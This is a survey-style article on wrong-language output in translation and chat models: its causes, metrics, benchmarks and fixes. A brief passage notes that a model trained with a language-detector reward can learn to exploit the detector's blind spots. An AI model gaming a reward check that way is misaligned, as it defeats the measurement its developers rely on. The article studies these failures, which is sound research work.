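# Wrong-language output in language models as a case study of fine-tuning that fails to override earlier tendencies

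## What is wrong-language output, and why study it as a failure of fine-tuning?

Wrong-language output is text from a translation system or language model that is wholly or partly in a language other than the one required. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) report an example in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. They gave their translation model a French sentence about growing opposition to an Australian republic, preceded by a tag marking German as the target language. The model returned a fluent English sentence with the right meaning.

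That model could write German because its training data included English sentences with German translations. The data had no French sentences with German translations, since every pair had English on one side. Researchers call a translation direction with no training examples, such as French to German, a zero-shot direction.

General-purpose language models also produce wrong-language output, including models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) to do what users ask. The error therefore matters beyond translation, because it bears on the question of when a tendency from a model's early training survives the later training meant to replace it. In some cases, though, the later training itself seems to have introduced the tendency to write in English, so the question may be partly backwards.

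### Training, priors and language signals

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, write the probability of a whole translation *y* of a source sentence *x* as a product of these steps:

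p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The output is in German only if the model picks German tokens at step after step, because no single term in the product fixes the language. Each step depends on the tokens already written, so an early slip can put the rest in the wrong language too. Ha, Niehues and Waibel (2016), in *Toward Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Universal Encoder and Decoder*, noticed that when the first word was in the wrong language, the next ones tended to be as well. This is only a tendency, however. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that began the Russian word for chloroplast in English and finished it in Russian.

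The probabilities come from training in stages. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to predict missing or following tokens in a very large body of text. Google pretrained mT5 on roughly a trillion tokens of web text in 101 languages. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset. Supervised fine-tuning uses inputs paired with the answers the developer wants. In preference tuning, people mark which of two answers is better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation, which *InstructionCP* (2024) describes, does this without a separate scoring model.

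In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a procedure gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a fixed rule, such as one that checks whether a sum is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of score for its reasoning model R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

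The training stages after pretraining are comparatively small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the scoring model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Pretraining the largest version took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for the supervised stage and 60 for the reinforcement-learned model. The later stages had a large effect, even though one might expect pretraining habits to show through at that ratio. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

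A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to outputs before the training stage or instruction under discussion. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, and the odds form of Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what a language tag has to do:

odds of German over English, given the tag = odds without the tag × weight of the tag as evidence

Chen and colleagues trained their model on ten translation directions out of English and ten into it. If each direction had supplied equal data, English would have been the required output ten times as often as German, and the tag would have had to shift the odds more than tenfold to make German more likely than English. The real amounts were unequal, and a neural network doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, but this is roughly what Chen and colleagues mean when they write that the decoder, the part of the model that produces the output,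 "allocates a higher prior for English". Their model learned only from translation pairs, so its prior came from translation training. In a chat model, the prior of interest usually comes from pretraining.

Translation systems mostly use a tag to specify the output language. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, put one artificial token in front of the source sentence to name the target language and left the rest of the model unchanged. With that token, a model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could produce reasonable translations from Portuguese to Spanish. Ha and colleagues put a symbol at both ends of the sentence and suspected that even this signal was too weak.

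Chat models usually get no tag specifying the output language. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) distinguish implicit requests for a language, such as writing to the model in Korean, from explicit ones, such as writing in English and adding "Reply in Turkish." When Xue and colleagues tested mT5 on question answering, the model had only an implicit signal, the language of the passage and the question. Failing to follow a tag and missing an unstated convention may be different failures, even if the English output looks the same.

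### What researchers have called it

Researchers reported the error before it had a name. In 2016 Ha and colleagues found that about 9.5% of their German-to-French output sentences were in the wrong language, but they did not name the problem. *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reported the same fault in a significant fraction of zero-shot translations and treated it as a problem of generalisation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (January 2020) called it "wrong language generation".

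Three months later, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020) wrote of the "off-target translation issue" in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*. Later works, including *LCS* (2024), cite them for the term. In one of their French-to-German examples, the model copied the French sentence unchanged. In another, it produced a hybrid that starts "Les Member States have been consultedés". Off-target translation is still the usual name for the problem when the system's job is to translate.

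Xue and colleagues encountered the error after fine-tuning mT5 on English question answering and testing it in other languages. The model was supposed to copy a phrase from the passage, but it sometimes answered in English, giving "six years" instead of "seis años". They called this "accidental translation".

*Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks* (Chirkova and Nikoulina, 2024) lists "catastrophic forgetting" and "source language hallucination" as further terms for generation in the wrong language. Some of these terms imply a cause. "Forgetting", for example, implies that the model has lost the other languages, which may be false.

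InstructGPT, a model trained specifically to follow human intentions, is an early example of wrong-language output. Its fine-tuning data were almost entirely English, but Ouyang and colleagues found that it could also follow instructions in other languages. They write that it "often" answered in English when the instruction was in another language, but use "sometimes" in a figure caption, and they did not count how often it happened.

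The caption accompanies a successful example, in which InstructGPT was asked in French for a short French story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and wrote one. Given the same prompt, GPT-3 produced more story prompts of the same kind, all in French, instead of a story. The model without instruction training therefore failed the task but kept the language. This is only one hand-picked prompt, which is too little evidence to tell whether the English answers came from pretraining or from the fine-tuning.

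Two names for wrong-language output in chat models appeared in 2024. Zhang, Jin and colleagues called it "language inconsistency" in *Respond in my Language*. Marchisio and colleagues called it "language confusion" and distinguished confusion over a full response, a line or a single word. They meant the term only for errors, not for code-switching, the natural alternation between languages by bilingual speakers. Later work has adopted their term, including *TLPO* (2026), which proposes a training method against the problem.

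### Why the case is useful

Wrong-language output is easier to study than most failures of fine-tuning because people usually agree on which language was required, and a small language-identification program can easily check thousands of outputs. For most other failures, such as untruthful answers or unwarranted refusals, someone has to judge each case, and people often disagree. Marchisio and colleagues draw the same contrast between errors of form, which are obvious, and errors of content, such as invented facts, which are often subtle.

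It can be unclear whether an English word in a response is an error, since Japanese writers use English acronyms and a technical term may have no common native equivalent. *TLPO* uses two scoring rules in its experiments, one that does not penalise English words and one that counts every English word as an error. This ambiguity makes counts of single wrong-language words much less certain than counts of whole responses in the wrong language.

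The more important advantage is that researchers can often show that the model was able to do the right thing. When a model gets a proof wrong, it may lack the skill. But Chen and colleagues' system had learned to write German from English sources, and mT5 went back to Russian in the middle of a word. Chirkova and Nikoulina fine-tuned mT5 and similar models on English examples and found that smaller training steps almost eliminated wrong-language output, so the pretrained models already had the ability. It is less certain whether a more heavily fine-tuned copy still has it.

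Wrong-language output also seems to be partly separate from a lack of skill at the task. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) compared language confusion with how well task skills transferred from one language to another. The two correlated moderately for some tasks and models, but with no consistent pattern, and the paper concludes that confusion is "a distinct challenge".

### Three explanations and what they predict

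One explanation is that pretraining gave the model a strong prior towards English and fine-tuning included too few examples against it, so the prior survives on inputs that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. If so, the model should also make the error before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning should reduce it, most of all on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning examples. The unwanted language should be the one that dominated pretraining, whatever language the fine-tuning data were in.

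The rival account is over-generalised fine-tuning, in which the model learns a regularity that the developer never intended. Gu and colleagues give an early version for translation. If Spanish sentences in the training data always come with English translations, then the rule "Spanish in, English out" fits the data as well as following the tag does, and nothing in standard training favours the tag. Xue and colleagues suspected something similar in mT5, which had "never observed a non-English target during fine-tuning". *Respond in my Language* also attributes the bias towards English to instruction tuning.

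On this account, the pretrained model should answer in the right language more often than the fine-tuned one, and heavier fine-tuning on the same data should make wrong-language output more common. The unwanted language should be the one used in the fine-tuning data, so a model fine-tuned only on Spanish answers should reply to a German question in Spanish. Adding a few examples in other languages should help a great deal, because the answers would no longer all be in one language.

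An English answer alone doesn't show which of these two accounts is right, because English usually dominates both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning set. The experiments that can distinguish them either compare a model before and after fine-tuning or fine-tune it in a language other than English.

Reward-driven drift can happen without a gap in coverage or any example answers in English. If a model solves more problems when it reasons in English than in Ukrainian, a reward for correct answers will favour English reasoning, although nobody asked for it. The shift should build up during reinforcement learning, even on the kinds of input used in training, and move towards whichever language gets more reward. Harder problems should speed it up, and holding the model to the required language should reduce accuracy somewhat. If the language makes no difference to the score, this account predicts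 no steady drift.

The explanations can also be combined. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning amplifies the "linguistic prior that best optimizes reward". On this account, the model already favors a language before reinforcement learning, and the reward strengthens that preference.

### Three ways a trained behaviour can be lost

A behaviour can disappear on new inputs while the model's weights stay unchanged. Chen and colleagues' model, for example, produces German from English but fails to do so from French. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. To detect this kind of loss, one keeps the model fixed and varies the inputs.

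A model may also lose a behaviour when it is later trained on unrelated data. Johnson and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting as the abrupt loss of an earlier task while a network learns a new one. Ouyang and colleagues saw a milder loss when reinforcement learning lowered their model's scores on several public tests, including French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text back into the training reversed much of the decline. Researchers can check for such losses by running the same inputs through copies of the model saved before and after the later training. mT5 gained its ability to answer in many languages from pretraining, and fine-tuning put that ability at risk.

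Under reward pressure, a behaviour disappears because it stands in the way of a higher score. Reinforcement learning is also later training, so a loss counts as reward pressure only if the behaviour competed with the reward. French-to-English translation presumably did not compete with anything InstructGPT was rewarded for, but keeping to one language while reasoning may well compete. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, mixed languages, and connects this with the base model's training on several languages, chiefly English and Chinese. For R1, the developers added a reward for language consistency. This change also tests for reward pressure, since a loss caused by the reward should shrink when the reward no longer favours it.

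## How is wrong-language output measured, and how common is it now?

To test any of these explanations, researchers have to count wrong-language outputs the same way before and after changing the model or its inputs. Most counts rely on a language-identification program, or detector, which returns a probability for each language it covers. Measures differ in how much text the detector receives at once and in whether they count a whole response as a failure because of one slip.

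### From whole translations to single words

For translation systems the usual measure is the off-target rate:

off-target rate = translations detected in a language other than the target ÷ all translations

Each translation gets one label, so a German sentence with two English words in it usually counts as German. That is tolerable for single sentences, but a chat response can run to many lines and change language halfway. Marchisio and colleagues therefore scored responses at two levels. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses in which every line is in the required language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) covers only the responses that pass the line check, and gives the share of them without a stray word from another language. If R is the set of all responses, E_L the responses with a wrong-language line and E_W those with a wrong-language word, then:

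LPR = |R without E_L| / |R|

WPR = |R without E_L and E_W| / |R without E_L|

The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) is the harmonic mean of the two:

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

Suppose a model writes 100 responses. Twenty contain a wrong-language line, and 8 of the other 80 contain a wrong-language word. The line-level pass rate is 80%, the word-level pass rate is 72/80 = 90%, and their harmonic mean is about 84.7%. The share of responses with neither error is lower, at 72%.

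The harmonic mean is useful when a model fails badly. Marchisio and colleagues describe a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English. Its word-level pass rate can still be 100%, because the one Arabic response contains no English word, but the harmonic mean is 2%.

Pass rates also depend on how long the responses are. If every line has an independent 1% chance of being in the wrong language, a five-line response passes about 95% of the time and a twenty-line response about 82%, although the model is equally reliable in both. Graded scores avoid this. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce language confusion without further training, reports the average share of wrong-language tokens or lines in a response. The target word ratio is another graded score:

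target word ratio = words in the required language ÷ all words

*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the complement of this measure, called the contamination ratio. This is the number of wrong-language units in a response divided by the total number of units scored. Numerals, proper names and product names such as Zoom don't count as wrong-language.

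A more elaborate measure comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*. Their Language Confusion Entropy starts from p(x), the share of the output in each language x, and treats expected and unexpected languages differently:

H = − Σ (1 − p(x)) log p(x), over expected languages, − Σ p(x) log p(x), over unexpected languages

When a German prompt should get a German answer, output that is 90% German and 10% English scores 0.24 using natural logarithms, while output that is 10% German and 90% English scores 2.17. Ordinary entropy would be 0.33 in both cases because it measures only how mixed the output is.

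The measure has a weakness when an English prompt requests a German answer. Chen, Li and colleagues count both the instruction language and the response language as expected, so a German answer with 10% English and an English answer with 10% German both score 2.08. In their data, line-level entropy still correlated strongly with the line-level pass rate on prompts of this kind (rank correlation −0.87), so the simpler pass rate seems good enough for ranking models. Entropy is more useful at word level, where it covers languages that the pass rate largely misses.

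### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere introduced the pass rates along with a test set, the Language Confusion Benchmark. It covers 15 languages, including English, French, Korean, Hindi and Vietnamese. It has 2,600 monolingual prompts, in which a user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same language, and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, in which the user writes in English and requests an answer in one of the other 14 languages. The models wrote at most 100 tokens per answer, and fastText, a free language detector, checked the language of each line.

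The scores below are line-level pass rates, in percent, for instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024. The last column covers only the hardest cross-lingual prompts, which human annotators wrote for the benchmark.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 90.3 | 77.7 |
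| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |

Cohere's own model came first on the cross-lingual prompts. Meta's Llama 3 came last, and it didn't answer a single Korean prompt entirely in Korean. The next release, Llama 3.1, raised the monolingual average from 46% to 99%, so whatever caused the failure was not a fixed property of models of that size. (The base versions of Llama 2 and 3 did far better than the instruction-tuned ones, which bears on the cause.)

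Almost every model did worse on the complex prompts. Command R passed 89.7% of the prompts that came from real ChatGPT conversations but only 39.0% of the complex ones. The complex prompts are much longer, with a median of 159 words against 18, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear pattern when they sorted prompts by length, so they attribute the drop to complexity. Command R also passed about 85% of prompts in which the language instruction stood alone at the start or end, but 69% of those in which it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

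Researchers still use the benchmark. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports line-level pass rates on it, measured after showing each model four worked examples. The monolingual half no longer distinguishes between good models, since eight of the twelve models in the original test already scored above 98.5%. The 100-token limit also favours models that split text into many small tokens, because they write fewer words before the cut-off and so have fewer chances to slip into the wrong language. Models that give short answers also have fewer chances to slip.

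### What the detectors get wrong

FastText is quick because it is simple. As *OpenLID-v3* (2026) explains, it adds up numerical representations of the words in a text and of the short character sequences inside them. A classifier then turns the result into a probability for each language. A single word provides far fewer clues than a long sentence. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), a comparison of detectors, reports that the standard version covers 176 languages and was trained mainly on Wikipedia.

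Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, measured how much this matters for GlotLID, a detector of the same design that covers more than 2,000 languages. GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 on whole sentences but only 0.31 on single words. It labelled the fragment "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. When Radoła and colleagues trained a new detector on single words as well as sentences, the average for single words rose to 0.50, which is still too low to identify a word's language reliably.

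Detectors also struggle with text that mixes languages. When Radoła and colleagues accepted every language to which GlotLID gave a probability above 0.1, they got exactly the right pair of languages for 9% of the mixed-language sentences in their development set. Those sentences came from social media and recorded conversations, so they were messier than most model output, but the result suggests that a detector will miss much of the mixing within a line.

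Marchisio and colleagues worked around these weaknesses by running fastText only on lines of more than four words and removing prompts that called for a one-word answer, a list, code or equations. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but they provide little evidence of how often models use the wrong language in the excluded kinds of output.

The word-level test doesn't use language detectors. For six languages in non-Latin scripts, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian, it searches the response for words from an English dictionary, leaving out capitalised entries because many are names. For languages in Latin script, it searches for characters from outside that script. It therefore catches an English word in a Korean line but not in a French one, so word-level pass rates for the two languages are not comparable.

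Closely related languages cause another kind of error because they share many words and character sequences. This may explain why GPT-4o passed 99% or more of the benchmark's monolingual prompts in most languages but only 94% in Indonesian, where the other strong models also scored lower. Indonesian is very close to Malay, and fastText may have labelled some good Indonesian responses as Malay, but the pass rates alone can't show whether this happened.

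Detectors also can't determine whether a foreign word belongs in a text. Marchisio and colleagues removed questions about American presidents, parks and brands because a correct answer in Hindi might well contain English words. How researchers treat such words can determine the result. In *TLPO*'s tests, which treated English as neutral, one model passed 99% of the cross-lingual Chinese prompts and all the monolingual ones before any corrective training. This rule doesn't count slipping into English, the most common error, so the figures show only that the model rarely strayed into a third language. Errors that a detector misses matter more when it supplies a training reward, because a model can learn to exploit the gap.

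### Wrong-language output inside other scores

Translation researchers mostly judge quality with automatic metrics and don't always run a language detector first. Older metrics such as BLEU count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, so they score text in the wrong language near zero, particularly if the script differs. COMET, which has largely replaced them, is a multilingual language model fine-tuned to predict human ratings, and it is much less sensitive to which language the translation is in.

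Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested how COMET scores translations in the wrong language. They took one system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and scored them all as if Russian had been the target. The Russian translations got 0.853, the Ukrainian ones 0.797 and the Chinese ones 0.536. Fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source got 0.463, lower than even the Chinese translations. That ordering may be defensible as a judgement of meaning, but a system that wrote Ukrainian for every Russian request would score only slightly worse than a correct one. A version of COMET that works without a reference translation has no information about the required language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language detector first and setting the scores of wrong-language translations to zero.

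*Omnilingual MT* (2026), on translation for 1,600 languages, reports the same fault in newer metrics and tests a gentler version of that remedy. It multiplies each metric's score by GlotLID's confidence that the translation is in the target language. This brought every reference-free metric closer to human ratings. For xCOMET, a successor to COMET, the correlation rose from 0.316 to 0.391. A few reference-based metrics became slightly worse, presumably because the reference already gave them some information about the language and the detector added errors. *Omnilingual MT* also reports that off-target translations occur mostly when translating into languages with little training data, so ordinary translation scores are likely to hide the problem where it is most common.

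Tests of factual knowledge have the opposite problem, because they can record a language error as a false answer. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 500 English trivia questions. Before each question they put a Hindi sentence telling the model to ignore that sentence because it was irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B used Hindi script in 58% of its answers. Standard scoring, which checks for an exact match with an English answer, put its rate of confident wrong answers at 71%, up from 42% without the Hindi sentence.

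Marwah and colleagues read the 148 answers that had been right before and were now in Hindi script, and found that 120 were still right, such as "Colombia" in Hindi letters. Counting those 120 as correct lowers the error rate to 47%, so most of the apparent loss of knowledge was a change of script. The other four models used Hindi script in at most 1.2% of answers, so generalising from Llama 3.1 8B is risky.

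### What tests in 2026 found

The broadest recent comparison is by Zhan and colleagues, who tested 20 models on short tasks in English, Spanish and Chinese. The instruction, the text to work on and the required response could each be in any of the three languages. For example, a Spanish speaker might ask for a Chinese summary of an English e-mail. The team ran every task in all 27 combinations, or 2,430 prompts per model.

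On average, 90.5% of responses were in the required language. The figure was 97.5% when the instruction, the text and the required response were all in the same language, 93.9% when only the instruction differed, 91.3% when only the text did, and 86.0% when only the response did. When all three differed, it was 87.1%. Models therefore had the most trouble responding in a language that appeared in neither the instruction nor the text, and it barely mattered whether those two shared a language. Results also varied by required language, with 96.5% of responses correct for English, 89.0% for Spanish and 86.0% for Chinese.

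OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used the required language in 94.9% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 93.0%. Qwen3.5-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored highest, at 95.8%. These scores are lower than the near-perfect ones on the older benchmark partly because the rule is stricter. For example, "Room 327" in a Chinese answer counts as a failure. GPT-5.4's average contamination ratio was only 1.6%. If its passing answers contained no wrong-language material, its failing answers were on average about a third in the wrong language, which in such short answers can mean a word or two. Small gaps between models don't mean much, because human auditors who checked a sample of routine outputs overrode 7.3% of the automatic labels, including those for meaning and format.

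No wrong-language scores appear to have been published for the newest frontier models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The nearest evidence is on their predecessors' language range and comes from *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), which compares the languages that models list as supported with those that a language detector could confirm. Across 20 prompts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 languages, and the detector confirmed 134 for GPT-5.4 and 140 for Claude Opus 4.6. The detector may handle some of the unconfirmed languages badly, so the gap does not reliably measure the models' failures.

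Tests that use single prompts may also understate the problem in long conversations. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) had models act as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up and change records. The researchers tested Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino and Chinese, and used fastText to check the language of every turn. When they translated only the conversation and left the tools, company rules and records in English, the agents used the right language in 75–82% of turns, depending on the language. When they translated everything, the figure rose to 92–98%.

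Errors became more common as conversations went on. The correlation between turn number and the share of wrong-language turns was about 0.65 with English records and 0.73 with translated ones, and the agents' share reached roughly 12% and 7%, respectively, in later turns. The overall error rate is less clear than the trend, because a share that peaks around 12% is hard to reconcile with an average of 18–25% wrong turns. The two figures may use different denominators. In the setting with English records, the simulated customer, itself a language model, also drifted into the wrong language, so the agent may sometimes have followed it.

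Most of the drift was into English. It was strongest in Filipino, where English made up 11% of the agent's turns in an average task when the records were in English. But Filipinos mix English into ordinary speech, so some of those turns might not bother a real customer. Across all runs, the share of turns in the right language explained only about 1% of the variation in how consistently agents completed tasks.

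In Churiwal, Arora and colleagues' *KiranaBench* (2026), by contrast, an order fails if the message is in the wrong language. Language models run a simulated Indian neighbourhood shop for 30 days and order stock by e-mail. Each supplier reads English, Hindi or Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters) and refuses e-mails it can't read. The test identifies the language with a fixed rule based on scripts and common Hindi words instead of a trained detector. Suppliers refused 5% of e-mails from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B because of their language, 7% from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and 46% from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. All three are open models small enough to run on a shopkeeper's own hardware, so the results are weak evidence about frontier systems.

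The overall percentages make the first two models look better because they wrote mostly to English-reading suppliers and never failed with them. Among e-mails to Hindi and Hinglish suppliers, Qwen3.8 failed on 16 of 80 (20%), Gemma 4 on 29 of 74 (39%) and gpt-oss on 5,710 of 10,011 (57%). The Hindi samples are very small for two of the models, since Qwen3.8 sent only three e-mails to Hindi suppliers and Gemma 4 sent 24.

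The same models served customers about equally well in all three languages. A customer at the counter has just spoken, so the model can reply in the same language, but when it first e-mails a supplier it has no message to match. On the first day, Gemma 4 sent one price enquiry in English to three suppliers at once, although their names in the contact book ended in codes for English, Hinglish and Hindi. The Hinglish supplier replied that it hadn't understood.

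Models also sometimes wrote in Hindi when they should have written in English. Churiwal and colleagues programmed the English-reading suppliers to accept Hinglish and refuse only e-mails with a large share of Hindi script, but these suppliers still refused 1,119 of gpt-oss's 4,911 e-mails. A general preference for English can't explain these errors or Llama 3.1 8B's Hindi answers to English trivia questions.

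## Why do translation models trained around English pick the wrong language?

Most of the translation models in this section had no separate fine-tuning stage. Researchers trained each model once, from random weights, on sentence pairs that all had English on one side. A leaning towards English in these models must therefore come from an imbalance in that training data, whereas in a pretrained language model tuned for translation it might come from pretraining. These simpler models are easier to study because researchers know everything they learned from and can change one feature of the data at a time.

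The model's greater practice at writing English can't fully explain why it writes English when it should write another language. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, trained a model on English paired with five other languages. When it translated from English into German, 2.8% of the output was in the wrong language, compared with 49.6% when it translated into German from the other four languages. The model could write German reliably, but only when translating from English, the only language paired with German in its training.

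### Errors between well-resourced languages

The most detailed error counts come from Chen and colleagues, who trained their model on English paired with ten other languages. French and Czech had 10 million sentence pairs each, while Gujarati had only 80,000. They tested all 90 directions between the ten non-English languages, using 1,012 sentences per language. On average, 29% of translations were in the wrong language, and for Turkish to Gujarati it was 95%. Of the wrong-language translations, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the source.

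A lack of training data explains some of this, but not all of it. Translations into Gujarati were in the wrong language 77% of the time, and directions between two low-resource languages (Romanian, Turkish, Hindi and Gujarati) had an average rate of 50%. But directions between two high-resource languages (French, Czech, German and Finnish) had a rate of 27%, higher than the 21–23% for directions that paired a high-resource language with a low-resource one. Translations into German, which had 4.6 million training pairs, were in the wrong language 24% of the time, compared with 14% for Turkish, which had 180,000 pairs, and 9% for Romanian, which had 500,000.

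### Shared tokens and the lost target signal

Chen and colleagues suspected that information about the target language was being lost in the encoder, the part of the model that turns the source sentence into vectors for the decoder. They gave the model the same French sentences with each target tag in turn, averaged the encoder's output for each sentence, and plotted the results in two dimensions. Only the sentences tagged for Turkish and Romanian, the two target languages with the lowest off-target rates, formed tight clusters. Sentences tagged for the better-resourced languages were mixed with one another and with those tagged for English. A decoder that receives nearly the same vectors for "into German" as for "into English" will tend to produce the language it produced most often in training. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

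The proposed reason for the loss is the shared vocabulary. Most multilingual models use one list of tokens for all languages, so the German word "in" and the English word "in" are the same token. To measure how much two languages overlap, the team computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their token frequencies:

D(A‖B) = Σₓ A(x) log (A(x) / B(x))

A(x) is the share of token x in text in language A, and B(x) is its share in language B. The divergence is zero if both languages use every token equally often, and it grows as their vocabularies become more different. To remove the effect of data size, Chen and colleagues trained another model on 500,000 sentences per direction and dropped the three languages with too little data. The divergence from target to source had an average correlation of −0.77 with the off-target rate, so languages with similar vocabularies tended to have more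 off-target translations.

This correlation has two weaknesses. Only seven languages remained besides English, so each source language had just six possible targets, and languages that share words usually share grammar and history too. Chen and colleagues offer an indirect explanation for why a resemblance between French and German would lead to English output. When the decoder learns to write tokens that belong to many languages, the tokens no longer show which language it is writing, so training ties them only weakly to the tag and the decoder reverts to English.

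They tested this by giving each language its own tokens in the decoder, which cut the off-target rate from 29% to 5%. The mixed-up region in the encoder plot also disappeared, although the encoder's vocabulary hadn't changed. This is much better evidence than the correlation, because it comes from an intervention. But separate vocabularies need many more token vectors, so the model grew from 308 million to 515 million parameters.

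Language-aware vocabulary sharing, their cheaper alternative, splits only the tokens that cause the most overlap:

1. Build a shared vocabulary of 54,000 tokens, which leaves room for 10,000 more within the usual 64,000.
2. For each token and each pair of languages, find how often the token occurs in each language and keep the smaller figure. If a token makes up 2% of German text and 1% of English text, its score for that pair is 1%. A token that is common in only one of the two scores close to zero.
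3. Rank all the scores and work down from the top, adding a labelled copy of the token for each of the two languages, until the 10,000 places are full.
4. Train the model to write the labelled copies. For example, the French word "a" becomes "a_fr".
5. Strip the labels from the finished translation.

The ranking is a shortcut for finding the vocabulary with the greatest average divergence between languages, since checking every choice would take far too long. With labelled tokens in the decoder, the off-target rate fell to 8%. The model stayed at 308 million parameters, training needed no extra resources, and translation to and from English was as good as before. A vocabulary of 54,000 shared tokens with no labelled ones gave a rate of 33%, so the smaller base vocabulary doesn't explain the gain.

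The researchers expected the method to help directly only where languages share an alphabet. But the wrong-language rate for translations into Hindi fell from 25% to 2%, although no other language in the experiment uses Hindi's script. Shared words can't be the direct cause there, so the labels may strengthen the tag more generally. On OPUS-100, Zhang and colleagues' collection of 55 million sentence pairs linking English with 99 other languages, the method lowered the rate only from 72% to 58%.

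### When the source language predicts the output language

Gu and colleagues, who pointed out that the rule "Spanish in, English out" fits the training data, also measured how closely a model follows such rules. They asked for every combination of source and target language and used a detector to identify the language of each output. If *i* is the source language and *z* the output language, their mutual information is:

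I(i; z) = Σ p(i, z) log [p(i, z) / (p(i) p(z))]

This is zero if the source language provides no information about the output language, as it should be when the model follows the tag. In practice they used a simpler average over the language pairs. In a run with large training batches, the mutual information rose during training and zero-shot quality fell, even though the model kept improving on the directions it was trained on. In one Russian-to-Chinese example from another dataset, English words appeared in the output at later checkpoints and eventually dominated it. The model therefore got worse at following the tag by fitting its training data better, as one would expect from over-generalisation.

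A smaller experiment isolates the cause. In *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model only on German to English and English to French. The source language always determined the output language, so the tag added no information. The model scored 6.0 BLEU on German to French, compared with 31.7 for translating through English in two steps. The researchers then added a task in which the model had to restore English sentences with some words masked. An English source could now require either English or French output, and only the tag showed which. German-to-French translation rose to 31.1 BLEU, although the model had still not seen any German sentences with French translations.

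When the same team added the new task to a model for Arabic, Chinese, Russian and English, the share of zero-shot translations in the right language rose from 57% to 96%, even though the task increased the share of English among the training outputs. If the model wrote English simply because English was so frequent, that increase should have made the problem worse. The frequency of English probably still affects which language the model falls back on, but a redundant tag seems to matter more.

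Pretraining the decoder can also make the language tag useful. Gu and colleagues first trained the model to write sentences with the source blanked out, so the tag was its only clue to the language. The zero-shot average on the same four languages rose from 15.0 to 30.6 BLEU.

Another way to break the link is to add training pairs without English. Rios, Müller and Sennrich (2020), in *Subword Segmentation and a Single Bridge Language Affect Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, had 5 million training pairs between English and each of four other languages, and added about 350,000 pairs each for German–Czech and Finnish–French. In the six directions that still had no training data, the share of English output fell from 1.7% to 0.8%, and translation quality rose from 20.9 to 24.0 BLEU. *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reports that wrong-language translations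 never occurred on datasets with more than one central language, such as English and German together.

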